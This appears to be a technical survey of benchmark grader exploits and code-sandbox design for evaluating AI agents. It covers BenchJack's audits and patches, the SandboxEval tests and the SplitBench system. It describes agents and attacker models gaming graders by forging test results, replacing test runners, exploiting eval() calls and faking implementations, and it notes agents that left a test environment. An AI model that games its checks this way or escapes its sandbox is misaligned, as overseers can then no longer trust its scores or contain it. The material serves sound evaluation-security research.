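Several patches failed because they blocked only one form of an attack. In SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so larger ones survived. In SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected submissions that touched certain automatically loaded files, but Python also runs a project's ordinary files when the tests import them. In Terminal-Bench, the harness put secret random markers around the test output and ignored anything printed elsewhere. But the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so its forged results appeared between the markers.

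Wang and colleagues then repeated the patch-and-attack cycle three times on the four benchmarks that had done best. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, and the other two ended below 10%. In the abstract they describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is wrong for AgentBench, where the first exploit passed 33%. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, so others may exist.

A grader that nobody can pass also has a low hack rate. Wang and colleagues report how often exploits succeed after the patches, but not how often honest solutions do. Some patches probably lower honest agents' scores. The OSWorld patch gives zero on any task whose expected value comes from the virtual machine, however well the agent does the work. The SWE-bench Verified patch rejects any change to a project's main configuration files, though a genuine fix may need to change them.

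Other evidence suggests this risk is large. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write new tests to block wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, then ran each test on the project's real fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the real fix. In a run without this check, a model acting as judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs.

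### Bugs and design choices

Wang and colleagues attribute the failed repairs to flaws that are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". They think the best predictor of a lasting patch is whether the data the grader reads comes from a different process, container or user account than the agent's. Patching the grader achieves little if the agent can overwrite the program that produces that data.

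Separating the agent from the grader seems necessary for a patch to work, but not sufficient. FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench all kept the agent and grader in one container, and their patches barely helped. MLE-bench's patch moved both the private answers and the grading out of the agent's container, but 74 of 75 tasks still passed because the answers could be rebuilt from public data.

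SWE-bench Pro is weaker evidence for the value of isolation than it first appears. BenchJack passed 23% of its tasks, against 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and Wang and colleagues credit SWE-bench Pro's stronger isolation, including a read-only workspace and no network. However, 465 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks come from non-Python projects, for which BenchJack found no new exploit. It passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, or 64%. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, so the fairer comparison is 64% against 80%. The isolation may have helped, but much of the gap between 23% and 80% could come from BenchJack being better at attacking Python's test runner.

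The explanation is also hard to refute because Wang and colleagues formed it after seeing the results. They cite AgentBench and OSWorld as successes for one component and failures for another.

An unneeded eval() is a bug that a patch can remove. In AgentBench, OSWorld, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, the patches replaced it with a parser or a short list of permitted operations, and none of the later exploits used those lines. NetArena's patch, by contrast, kept exec() in the grader's process.

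Removing an unneeded eval() takes little work and the fix tends to last, but it may hardly change the hack rate. After both eval() calls were removed from Terminal-Bench, 95% of its tasks were still hacked because the container was still shared. The main benefit is to the host's security, because an agent's answer no longer runs with the grader's privileges.

### The checklist's rules for input

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. Four of its items deal with input to the grader:

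1. Never call eval(), exec() or a dynamic import on text that the agent controls.
2. Read structured data with a proper parser.
3. If dynamic evaluation is necessary, use a sandboxed interpreter with restricted built-in functions and no access to files.
4. Check all agent output against the expected format before processing it.

The fourth item alone would have stopped the AgentBench exploit. The first leaves out shell commands and pickle files, although BenchJack's own scan looks for both. Read literally, it also forbids any test that imports the agent's code, and SWE-bench needs such tests.

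The third item should also require the interpreter to run in a separate process, because NetArena's patch nearly met the item as written and still failed.

Another item, listed under adversarial testing, may be more useful than all four. For this item, reviewers go through every input that the scorer reads and ask "what if the agent controlled this?" Doing so would have led someone to OSWorld's desktop setting.

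### What the audit cannot establish

BenchJack reads the grader's source code before it attacks, while an agent in an ordinary evaluation usually sees only its task. The AgentBench exploit required the names of two functions inside the grader, which a model could hardly guess. A model might know them from training because the code is public, but Wang and colleagues concede that models may find such exploits hard to build in practice.

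The same group also wrote the taxonomy, built the tool and decided what counted as success. The tool looks for eight classes of flaw, so its findings fall into those eight. Wang and colleagues drew the taxonomy from earlier incidents, and they had built the SWE-bench exploit by hand before the audit, so finding it again is not an independent discovery. A second version of BenchJack, packaged as an add-on for coding agents, contains worked examples from SWE-bench, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, but the published figures come from the other version. All this casts little doubt on the exploits, because each one either passes or fails, but the split of the 219 findings by class deserves less confidence.

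A benchmark can also be exploitable without anyone's published score being false. Rajan tested DeepSWE by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack it, and the model found a way to pass 9 of 112 tasks (8%) with a wrong solution. Language models also reviewed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the public leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and they concern weak tests, not code execution. Still, they suggest that models use far fewer of a benchmark's weaknesses than are available.

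### What other audits found

An earlier audit reached the opposite verdict on some benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks, four of which BenchJack later attacked. They checked whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test and whether a pass means that the agent did the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first criterion and seven with the second.

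The reviewers recorded that they had found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench and that the evaluation process was secure. For WebArena, they wrote that the agent could not reach the files with the answers, but BenchJack's exploit opened those files in the agent's browser. Their checklist covers cleaning up between tasks and hiding the answers, but not whether the grader runs agent-controlled data. Reviewers using a checklist mostly find the problems it lists, which is a reason to be cautious about the newer checklist too.

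Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because the correct response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged. The newer checklist should catch this flaw too, because it tells designers to run an agent that gives empty answers on every task. But BenchJack searches only for ways to inflate scores, whereas Zhu and colleagues also looked for errors that make scores too low, such as the website changes that had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld.

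Shortcuts can also show up in ordinary runs. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe pilot tests of their security benchmark, where an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a difficult attack. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it was contacting the server directly. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by up to 10%, and a stricter check on a different type of attack lowered them by up to 32.5%.

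Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026 and revised that November, covers environments that developers use for training. The attacker was a language model that saw the issue, the tests and part of the real fix, and tried to write an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), and the newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8%. The hack rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the benchmark. The first version of the paper reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it counted three correct fixes as hacks.

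The same paper examines data already used for training. Of 873 successful attempts from the training set for the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that passed the tests. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned stored answers. The rates in two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. Most of these patches exploited incomplete tests, and replacing an eval() call would not have stopped them.

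Rajan also summarises several larger audits from 2026. One used separate agents to attack, repair and solve 1,968 terminal tasks and found that an agent could cheat on 323 of them, about 16%. Another ran a similar loop with the verifier in an isolated sandbox and reduced Claude Opus 5's success in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. That is far below the 95% that remained after BenchJack's single round of patches in a shared container, but the attackers and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

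Newer releases also look harder to exploit. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 to attack the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1, with one attempt per task, no attack on the test runner or the reward file succeeded. The only attack that succeeded was on a task that asked for a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean checks it, and the submitted file used such code to switch off the check.

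## Sandboxes that contain executed code, and how they are tested

A grader that has to run a submitted program, patch or Lean proof needs a sandbox to limit what the code can reach.

Whether a sandbox contains executed code depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or contact a server, and the kernel grants or refuses the request. But the kernel is a large program with flaws. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. A sandbox can therefore reduce the requests that reach the host's kernel, or put another kernel between the code and the host.

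### From a separate process to a container

The weakest layer is a separate process with limits on time and memory, as in HumanEval's harness. Linux can cap a process's CPU time, its memory and the size of the files it writes. These caps stop endless loops and runaway memory use, and they add almost no overhead. The process still shares the grader's user account, files, network connection and kernel. HumanEval's reliability_guard disables some Python functions within the process but leaves its permissions unchanged.

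The caps also miss some resource use. A limit on processor time doesn't count the time a program spends asleep, so the grader also needs a limit on elapsed time. The usual memory limit applies to each process separately, so a program can use more memory in total by starting many processes. Linux's control groups prevent this by limiting the combined memory use of a group of processes.

Running submitted code under a separate user account without administrator rights protects files. If the answers and scores belong to the grader's account and the permissions are right, the kernel won't let the submitted code read or change them. The code can still use the network and read every file that is open to all users. This layer requires little except care with permissions, since one mistake exposes a file. People often leave it out. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry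 survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

With system-call filtering, the operator lists the requests that a program may make to the kernel. A filter might allow the program to read files that are already open but not to create a network connection. Blocking a call also stops the program from exploiting flaws in the kernel code that handles it. Allowed calls still go directly to the host's kernel, so the program remains "one system call away from host compromise", in the words of gVisor's security introduction. Filters are also hard to write, because a strict one breaks legitimate programs and a few calls cover so many different functions that no simple rule makes them safe.

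*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines filters with kernel rules about files and network ports. The tool needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. It behaved correctly in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to connect to a host that was not on the permitted list. The checks did not cover attacks on the kernel, which Wang and Zheng say the tool is not meant to stop. They recommend using a small virtual machine instead when one machine runs hostile programs from several parties.

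A container gives a group of processes its own view of the computer, with a separate file system, process list and network. Code inside cannot access the host's files unless the operator shares them, but the container still uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products, one of which, Daytona, uses ordinary containers. The kernel version reported inside Daytona was identical to the host's. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore also exists inside the container until the operator updates the host.

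Misconfigured containers are also unsafe, as AgentBench's shared Docker socket showed, and Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can already exploit them. The other drawbacks grow with the number of tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists large amounts of storage for prebuilt images, slow set-up and the need for permission to manage containers. That permission is also a security risk, as it was in AgentBench.

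### The Judge sandbox

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox named Judge that combines most of these layers. The group, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, needed to run many solutions to programming-contest problems, partly to produce tests for training models.

Judge starts with administrator rights, switches to an unprivileged account before it runs the solution, and stops if the switch fails. It gives the program a network with no connections and makes the file system read-only except for one working folder. It caps processor time and memory, and limits each file to 64 MB. Judge also intercepts the program's system calls and ends the program at the first call not on an allowlist. C and C++ programs may use 78 calls. Python programs may use 312, because the Python interpreter needs many of them.

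Fu, Yang and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a common Linux tool for restricting programs, on problems from the CodeContests dataset.

| Test | Firejail | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8,234 problems, public tests: solutions passed | 6,851 | 7,058 |
| Same run: time | 1,006 seconds | 902 seconds |
| 100 tests per problem: solutions passed | 6,241 | 6,327 |
| Same run: time | 28,014 seconds | 15,514 seconds |

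The difference in speed is about 45% when each problem has many tests. The solutions came with the dataset and should mostly be correct, so the 207 extra passes in the first run are probably correct programs that Firejail had slowed down or blocked. Judge still failed about 14% of the solutions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Fu, Yang and colleagues report no attempt to break out of either sandbox, so none of this measures security. Judge intercepts calls with ptrace, a Linux facility that debuggers use, and gVisor's developers list two common problems with such sandboxes. First, an approved call still goes to the host's kernel, where it could exploit any flaws. This clearly applies to Python, since its 312 calls are most of what Linux offers. Second, a program with several threads may be able to change a call's arguments after the sandbox checks them but before the kernel uses them.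 This matters less if Judge looks only at which call the program makes.

### A second kernel

gVisor answers the program's system calls itself. Its central component, the Sentry, is a new implementation of much of Linux that runs as an ordinary, heavily restricted program on the host. When a sandboxed program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and replies, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Other requests do require help from the host, and the Sentry then makes a call of its own from a short list. It never passes the program's call through. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to break out, and the two share no code.

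Programs running in gVisor cannot use Linux features that the Sentry lacks, and their system calls take longer. The gVisor project (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent uses gVisor to train agents on tasks like those in SWE-bench. Checking compatibility by hand did not scale, so AI agents now analyse the failures. In a grader, an incompatibility can cause a measurement error by making a correct patch fail its tests. Operators should therefore run the known correct solutions in the sandbox before grading anything else there.

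A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own, and the processor's hardware enforces the boundary around it. Brooker (2020) recounts that engineers used to see a choice between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. Amazon built Firecracker (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) to avoid that choice when it runs many customers' programs on the same hardware. Firecracker leaves out most of the devices that a virtual machine normally imitates, which gives an attacker less code to exploit. Among the devices it keeps, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists a network card, a disk and a keyboard with a single button, which resets the machine.

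*SideKernel* (2026) explains that code that takes over the kernel inside a Firecracker virtual machine must also defeat the monitor, the program that runs the machine, to reach the host. Each machine has its own monitor, but all the machines on a host share the host's kernel and processor. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine prevents side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's secrets from effects such as timing.

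Firecracker uses little memory for a virtual machine. Container Journal's *AWS Adds MicroVMs for Containers and Serverless Computing Frameworks* reports a little over 5 MiB for each machine, on top of what the system inside needs. The host must support hardware virtualisation, which rented cloud machines do not always offer. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, recommends gVisor when hardware virtualisation is unavailable. According to AWS's description, Firecracker also does not support graphics cards or other accelerators, so in that form it would not suit a benchmark whose tasks train models on them.

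The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng. They measured only Sandlock and a standard Docker installation themselves, so the other figures are better read as rough guides.

| Isolation | Kernel that answers the code | Start-up | Main other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's, with fewer calls | 6 ms | Rules for each kind of program |
| Firejail and similar tools | The host's, with fewer calls | 30 ms | Rules for each kind of program |
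| Firecracker | A separate Linux kernel | 100 ms | Reserved memory, hardware support |
| gVisor | The Sentry | 200 ms | Missing features, slower calls |
| Docker without administrator rights | The host's | 300 ms | Stored images |

If these figures are about right, speed is a poor reason to choose an ordinary container over a stronger sandbox. Starting a new Firecracker machine for each of HumanEval's 32,800 programs, at 100 milliseconds each, would take about 55 minutes in sequence and much less in parallel. Large environments take longer to prepare, but an operator can save a prepared sandbox and restore it for every attempt. Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Blink and it's back*, restored a 2 GiB gVisor sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk and in 71 milliseconds when the data was already in memory.

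Products that use the same isolation technology can differ in how safe they are. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks a program could reach in each product's default configuration. Among products that use virtual machines, the count was 7 for E2B, which runs on Firecracker, 11 for microsandbox and 12 for Arrakis. It was 5 for gVisor and 11 for Daytona, which uses containers. The counts somewhat overstate the risk for virtual machines, because the features a program reaches there usually belong to the virtual machine's own kernel rather than the host's. However, Arrakis also gave programs access to the host's virtualisation interface, which they had no obvious need for.

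Outdated sandboxes are another problem, because published fixes protect only the operators who install them. As of May 2026, E2B's default Firecracker build for self-hosting had gone 399 days without an update, although newer builds existed.

### Network rules and keys

OpenAI ran programs written by Codex, the model that HumanEval was made to test, in a sandbox that combined isolation from the host with network rules. Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent these programs from changing the host or network, remaining there after the test, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They chose gVisor as the main protection for the host because a malicious program in an ordinary container could compromise the host through shared resources. gVisor does not protect other machines on the same network if the program can connect to them, so firewall rules blocked all incoming and outgoing connections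 except those that controlled the experiment. OpenAI loaded these rules into the kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs there.

This was a strong design for 2021 and is still close to common practice. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial on training models to write code, also runs the generated programs in gVisor, separately from the program that directs the training.

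Blocking all network access is the easiest rule to get right, and most tests of a sorting function or a date library need no connection. If a project has to download packages, the harness can allow this during installation and cut the connection before the tests start. For tasks that need the network throughout, an operator can list the permitted addresses, but Wang and Zheng point out that this is not enough by itself, since one address can host both a legitimate service and an attacker's. Sandlock can also check the host name, path and type of each web request. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the contents.

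Keys need separate treatment because code can misuse them without escaping the sandbox. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the process that started it. A harness that holds a key for a commercial model may therefore unintentionally pass it to every submission. The remedy is to start the submitted code with no environment variables and add only the ones it needs.

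If the code must use a service that requires a key, a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and send the code's requests. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox for agents that works this way. Its developers knew of no other product that, as shipped, keeps an agent's keys out of the sandbox while letting the agent use them. The code cannot steal the key because it never receives it, but it could still run up a large bill, so the outside program needs to limit the code's use of the service.

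### What SandboxEval tests

With this many settings, an operator can easily believe in a protection that is not switched on. Rabin and colleagues, at the Digital Safety Research Institute of UL Research Institutes, wrote SandboxEval to check. It consists of 51 short Python programs that run where a grader would run a model's code and try things that the code should perhaps not be able to do:

- 19 tests look for information, such as the system's users, running processes, environment variables and folders.
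- 17 tests concern the file system, for example whether the code can rename, overwrite or take ownership of files.
- 8 tests try to contact the outside world, by web request, email or text message, among other ways.
- 7 tests cover dangerous operations, such as filling the disk, gaining administrator rights or shutting the system down.

Rabin and colleagues first tried to generate these programs with Code Llama, a family of programming models, then wrote them by hand. Only about 16% of the generated programs were valid Python, or 40% after the researchers removed the surrounding explanations. All the models, including the version trained for safer use, attempted every malicious task, but most of their programs needed repairs to run.

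The tests targeted Dyff, an assessment platform from the same institute. Dyff already had most of the layers described above. It runs untrusted code in gVisor, in its own container, under an ordinary user account, with limits on time and resources. A network rule blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs, and the code gets read-only copies of the data.

The researchers ran the information tests directly. To avoid damaging the system, they checked the code's access rights to the file system instead of changing any files, and used harmless substitutes for dangerous operations. For example, if the code could write to a folder, they took this as a sign that it might be able to fill the disk.

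All the attempts at outside contact and all the dangerous operations failed. By itself, this would be modest evidence, because Rabin and colleagues counted a test as "denied" whenever it did not produce the expected result, so a test with a bug would look the same as a working sandbox. But they also ran the programs on a research laptop without a sandbox, where every attempt at outside contact succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. So the tests do work, and Dyff's settings stopped them. The laptop is a realistic comparison, since Rabin and colleagues have seen individual researchers run model-written code on their own machines with few or no protections.

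Most of the information tests succeeded on Dyff, but most of these sandbox failures are probably harmless. Programs often need the time zone or the number of processors. The folders that the code could list were the container's own, and gVisor's kernel hid other users and their processes. A search also found 5,901 writable files, but the code could write only in /tmp, a folder for temporary files, and in /proc, where Linux presents information about running processes as files. Many of the 5,901 were therefore probably not stored files.

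The environment variables were a more serious finding because they included keys, network addresses and hashes (short codes computed from data). With the network closed, the code could not send a key to anyone directly, but it could have written one into its output, which people outside the sandbox later read.

The tests led Rabin and colleagues to review whether the container needed these variables, review the network rules, and check that the writable folders could not be used to reach the host. They say the exercise identified further improvements to the configuration, but they do not name any setting they changed or say what the keys were for.

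SandboxEval is most useful for finding a forgotten setting, and an operator could rerun it after every configuration change. It is a weak test of how a sandbox would withstand a determined attack, because none of the 51 programs exploits a flaw in the kernel or in gVisor. Operators now have reason to want tests that exploit such flaws too, since OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists more isolated sandboxes among the company's responses.

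### Flaws in the service around the sandbox

The programs that manage a sandbox can be less secure than the sandbox itself. Judge0, an open-source service unrelated to Kuaishou's Judge, runs submitted programs and returns their results. In 2024, Tanto Security reported three critical flaws in it. Attackers could use them to run code outside the sandbox and take over the host, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Judge0 Lead to Sandbox Escape, Host Takeover*.

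Two of the three Judge0 flaws were link-following flaws, in which a trusted program handles a file without checking whether it is a pointer to another file. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-28189* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that one of these had little effect by itself but let an attacker bypass the fix for the other. The third was an unsafe default configuration that let users misdirect the service's own network requests, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29021* (2024). The UAE Cyber Security Council also warned about all three. Version 1.13.1 fixes them, so an operator whose grader depends on Judge0 should check that it runs this version or a later one.

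The link-following flaws resemble the eval() call in OSWorld. In both cases the isolation worked as designed, but a trusted program outside the sandbox mishandled something that untrusted code had left inside it.

### A safe host with a false score

A sandbox protects the host machine, but it doesn't prevent the code inside from tampering with its own score. HumanEval's harness runs the model's program in the same process as the tests, so even in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network access or credentials, the program could forge a pass without escaping.

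OpenAI's goals for the Codex sandbox did not include preventing a program from changing its own score, since all of them concerned the host and the network. SandboxEval, which Rabin and colleagues designed for the scoring step, would not detect such a change either, because none of its tests involves changing a score. An operator could easily add one by submitting a program that is known to be wrong and is written to alter its result.

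Running the tests in a fresh sandbox removes any processes and altered tools that the agent left behind, but the sandbox still has to contain the submitted code. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the verifier of their Terminal-Bench tasks to a separate container with a clean image and then strengthened it in several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded in 63% of its attempts, because the agent's code still ran in the container where the verifier computed the verdict. Deciding the verdict outside that container could have changed the result, but isolating the container more strictly would not have.

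## SplitBench and the separation of running from judging

One way to keep the verdict out of the agent's reach is to assume that the agent's code controls the whole container where the tests run, and to decide the verdict outside it. Programming contest designers had this idea before AI benchmark builders did, because they also run programs whose authors want a high score.

### Advice from programming contests

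Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006) advised designers to treat a contest system like any other secure IT system. Mareš's *Security of Grading Systems* (2021) surveyed the attacks on automatic judges, including those of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Since 2010, contestants there have written functions that judging code calls within the same process.

Mareš gives a guessing game as an example. The judging code picks a whole number between 0 and a million, and the contestant's function has to find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than x?". Twenty yes-or-no answers are just enough, since they can distinguish 1,048,576 numbers. The judging code counts the questions in memory that the contestant's program can change. The program doesn't need to find the counter, because it can save a copy of the surrounding memory, ask its questions and then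 restore the copy.

The organisers tried to prevent such tricks by giving the judging code's functions cryptic names and marking genuine output with a secret string. Mareš calls this security by obscurity and reports that some contestants still cheated successfully. He advises keeping the trusted parts separate from all untrusted code, connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface, and checking correctness outside the sandbox. In the guessing game, the judge would run as a separate process that receives questions and sends back answers, so the contestant's program could not access the counter.

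Separation without a narrow interface achieves little. OSWorld's grader ran outside the agent's virtual machine, but it accepted text from inside and executed it.

In the contest advice, a submission is one program. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a coding agent instead leaves behind a modified environment, which may include altered tools, configuration files and running processes. They published SplitBench in November 2026 to apply the same principles to such submissions.

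### How "ace" reaches the grader

Take again the DeepSWE task in which `"abcdef"[::2]` must return "ace". The original test file contains the expression, the expected value and the comparison. SplitBench divides these between two programs. An untrusted program called the adapter runs the expression, and a trusted program called the Oracle holds the expected value and makes the comparison. Grading then takes six steps:

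1. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed in the language's project folder. It leaves out test files and compiled leftovers.
2. It copies these files onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the modified language there.
3. For each group of tests, it starts a new environment from that build, without network access, and the Oracle sends in the expressions.
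4. The adapter runs each expression and returns the result.
5. SplitBench checks the size and format of the reply.
6. The Oracle compares each result with the expected value and decides the verdict.

For this expression, the data are as follows, slightly simplified:

```
Sent to the adapter:     "abcdef"[::2]
Returned by the adapter: {"type": "*object.String", "value": "ace"}
Held by the Oracle:      "ace"
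```

The complete conversion of this task has 109 inputs in four groups. Its adapter is about 300 lines of code and its Oracle 259.

If the agent's code takes over the adapter, it still has to return the correct values to pass, because the Oracle checks them. In SWE-bench, code in this position only had to change "failed" to "passed". In SplitBench, a forged reply would have to contain "ace" for this expression, "fedcba" for `"abcdef"[::-1]`, and an error message for a step of zero. Code that can work all this out from the expressions has more or less implemented the feature. The agent's code could also return memorised values, since DeepSWE's tests are public, and SplitBench cannot prevent that.

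The reply is still agent-controlled data, so the Oracle must not repeat AgentBench's mistake. SplitBench accepts only a single JSON value within a size limit, and a schema sets bounds for every field. Safe parsing was not enough in one early conversion, where the Oracle allocated memory based on a number in the reply, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. In response, Houlamy and colleagues put a memory limit on every Oracle.

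An attempt fails if the adapter crashes, times out or returns a malformed reply. If Docker itself breaks down, the attempt has no verdict and never counts as a pass. This avoids the trouble that missing scores caused in MLE-bench.

The new environment for each group of tests also prevents code run in one group from interfering with another. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python side first, in the same environment as the compiled C program, so the Python code can replace that program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two sides in separate environments, so the Python code cannot replace the C program.

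When a task's only result is a file, nothing has to run. In a chess task, the Oracle reads the agent's moves from a file and compares them with the correct ones.

SplitBench sends no results back to the agent, following another lesson from contests. Mareš calculated that if a judge shows contestants how much time and memory their program used, each submission can leak roughly 13 bits about each hidden test, because the program can encode information in those two figures.

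### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. One agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote how each task is graded, and a second looked for ways to break the result until it had no further objections. They converted 180 tasks, at a median cost of about $10. The reviewing agent raised objections to 173 of the 180, including at least one security problem in 67, so automatic conversion without review would be unsafe.

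Conversion succeeded for 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89. Fourteen of the failures were tasks that SplitBench's design prevents it from grading. The rest failed for more ordinary reasons, such as being too large or having a reference solution that failed the task's own tests.

To check whether the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them, then ran both graders on the files each attempt left. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In the last, the program's results varied with timing.

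The 98.7% figure is slightly high because it leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench refused to grade when two conversions wrongly rejected symbolic links (files that point to other files). Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%. The comparison also leaves out five converted tasks because their original tests check things that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

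The converting agent also wrote attacks against each conversion, and SplitBench admitted only conversions that rejected all of them, so it necessarily accepted none of the 429 attacks. The original graders' result is more informative because they were not screened this way. They accepted 230 of the attacks (54%), including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of repairing it.

### Attacks by an agent that has read the grader

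The adaptive campaign was a fairer test because it ran after the conversions were finished. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each converted task twice. The first time, it had the task and a description of SplitBench's design. The second time, it also had the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

With full knowledge of the grading code, 126 of the 168 completed attempts failed (75%). With limited knowledge, 117 of 139 failed (84%). Houlamy and colleagues sorted the 64 passes by cause:

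| Why the attempt passed | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own tests were too weak | 14 | 33 |
| The agent used answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| The agent's code faked the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 | 0 |

The last row does not cover attempts to escape the container or attack the programs that control its network access. The instructions forbade both because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped the attacker, so the researchers reviewed that code themselves. The attacker also had only one attempt per task at each level, and a persistent attacker would probably have found more weaknesses.

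A conversion keeps the original tests, including the weak ones. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file. The attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million. In another, the agent has to reconstruct a neural network, and the attacker submitted one that returned the target it was given, so its measured error was zero. The Oracle correctly found that these submissions met the tests.

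The weak tests were concentrated in Terminal-Bench, which supplied only 68 of the 180 conversions but accounted for 28 of the 33 such passes with full knowledge. This may be because its tests often inspect a finished file, whereas DeepSWE's usually call new code with many inputs.

Ordinary maintenance may not find this kind of weakness. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the same version of Terminal-Bench in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1. Agents' scores then rose by up to 12 percentage points, which suggests the repairs mainly helped honest agents whose work the old tests had rejected.

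The three faked implementations show the limits of the protection against forged reports. In one task, the agent has to make a library reject certain values that contain a line break. The attacker left the library unchanged and instead wrote code that took over the adapter and reported a rejection whenever an input contained a line break. SplitBench's design assumes that such takeovers will happen, but the forged reply was also correct, because anyone who has read the task can predict the right answer. An Oracle is therefore much stronger when the tests expect values that are hard to produce without implementing the feature than when they expect "accepted" or "rejected".

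The two conversion errors were simple oversights. In the chess task, for instance, a comment in the Oracle's code gave away the expected answer.

Houlamy and colleagues also ran the attacker against the original graders, but the model's safeguards interfered with 264 of those 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed. SplitBench rejected 55 of these 71 when it graded the same files. The pass rate is unreliable because so many attempts are missing, but the 55 are real examples of cheating that the new design stopped.

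### Where other frameworks decide the verdict

The table compares where common frameworks run submitted code and where they decide the verdict. "Opening" means the main way the code can still influence the result.

| Framework | Where the submitted code runs | Where the verdict is decided | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually in the agent's sandbox | In a scorer on the host | Tools and files that the agent left in the sandbox |
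| SWE-bench harness | In a fresh container | In the harness, from a test log | The log |
| METR's Task Standard | In the agent's container | In the same container, under another user account | Anything the scorer loads or measures there |
| Harbor, shared container | In the agent's container | In the same container | Almost everything |
| Harbor, separate verifier | In a second container | In that second container | The files and code that the agent submitted |
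| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | In the verifier's container, under a restricted account | In the same container, outside that account | Whatever the task's author chooses to trust |
| SplitBench | In a fresh container for each group of tests | In the Oracle, on the host | Outputs that the agent can predict |

Inspect's scorers already run on the host, outside the agent's sandbox. A benchmark author could write one that sends inputs into a clean sandbox, collects the outputs and compares them on the host, which would come close to SplitBench. Inspect leaves that decision to the author, and a scorer that runs the tests in the agent's old sandbox works equally well on honest submissions.

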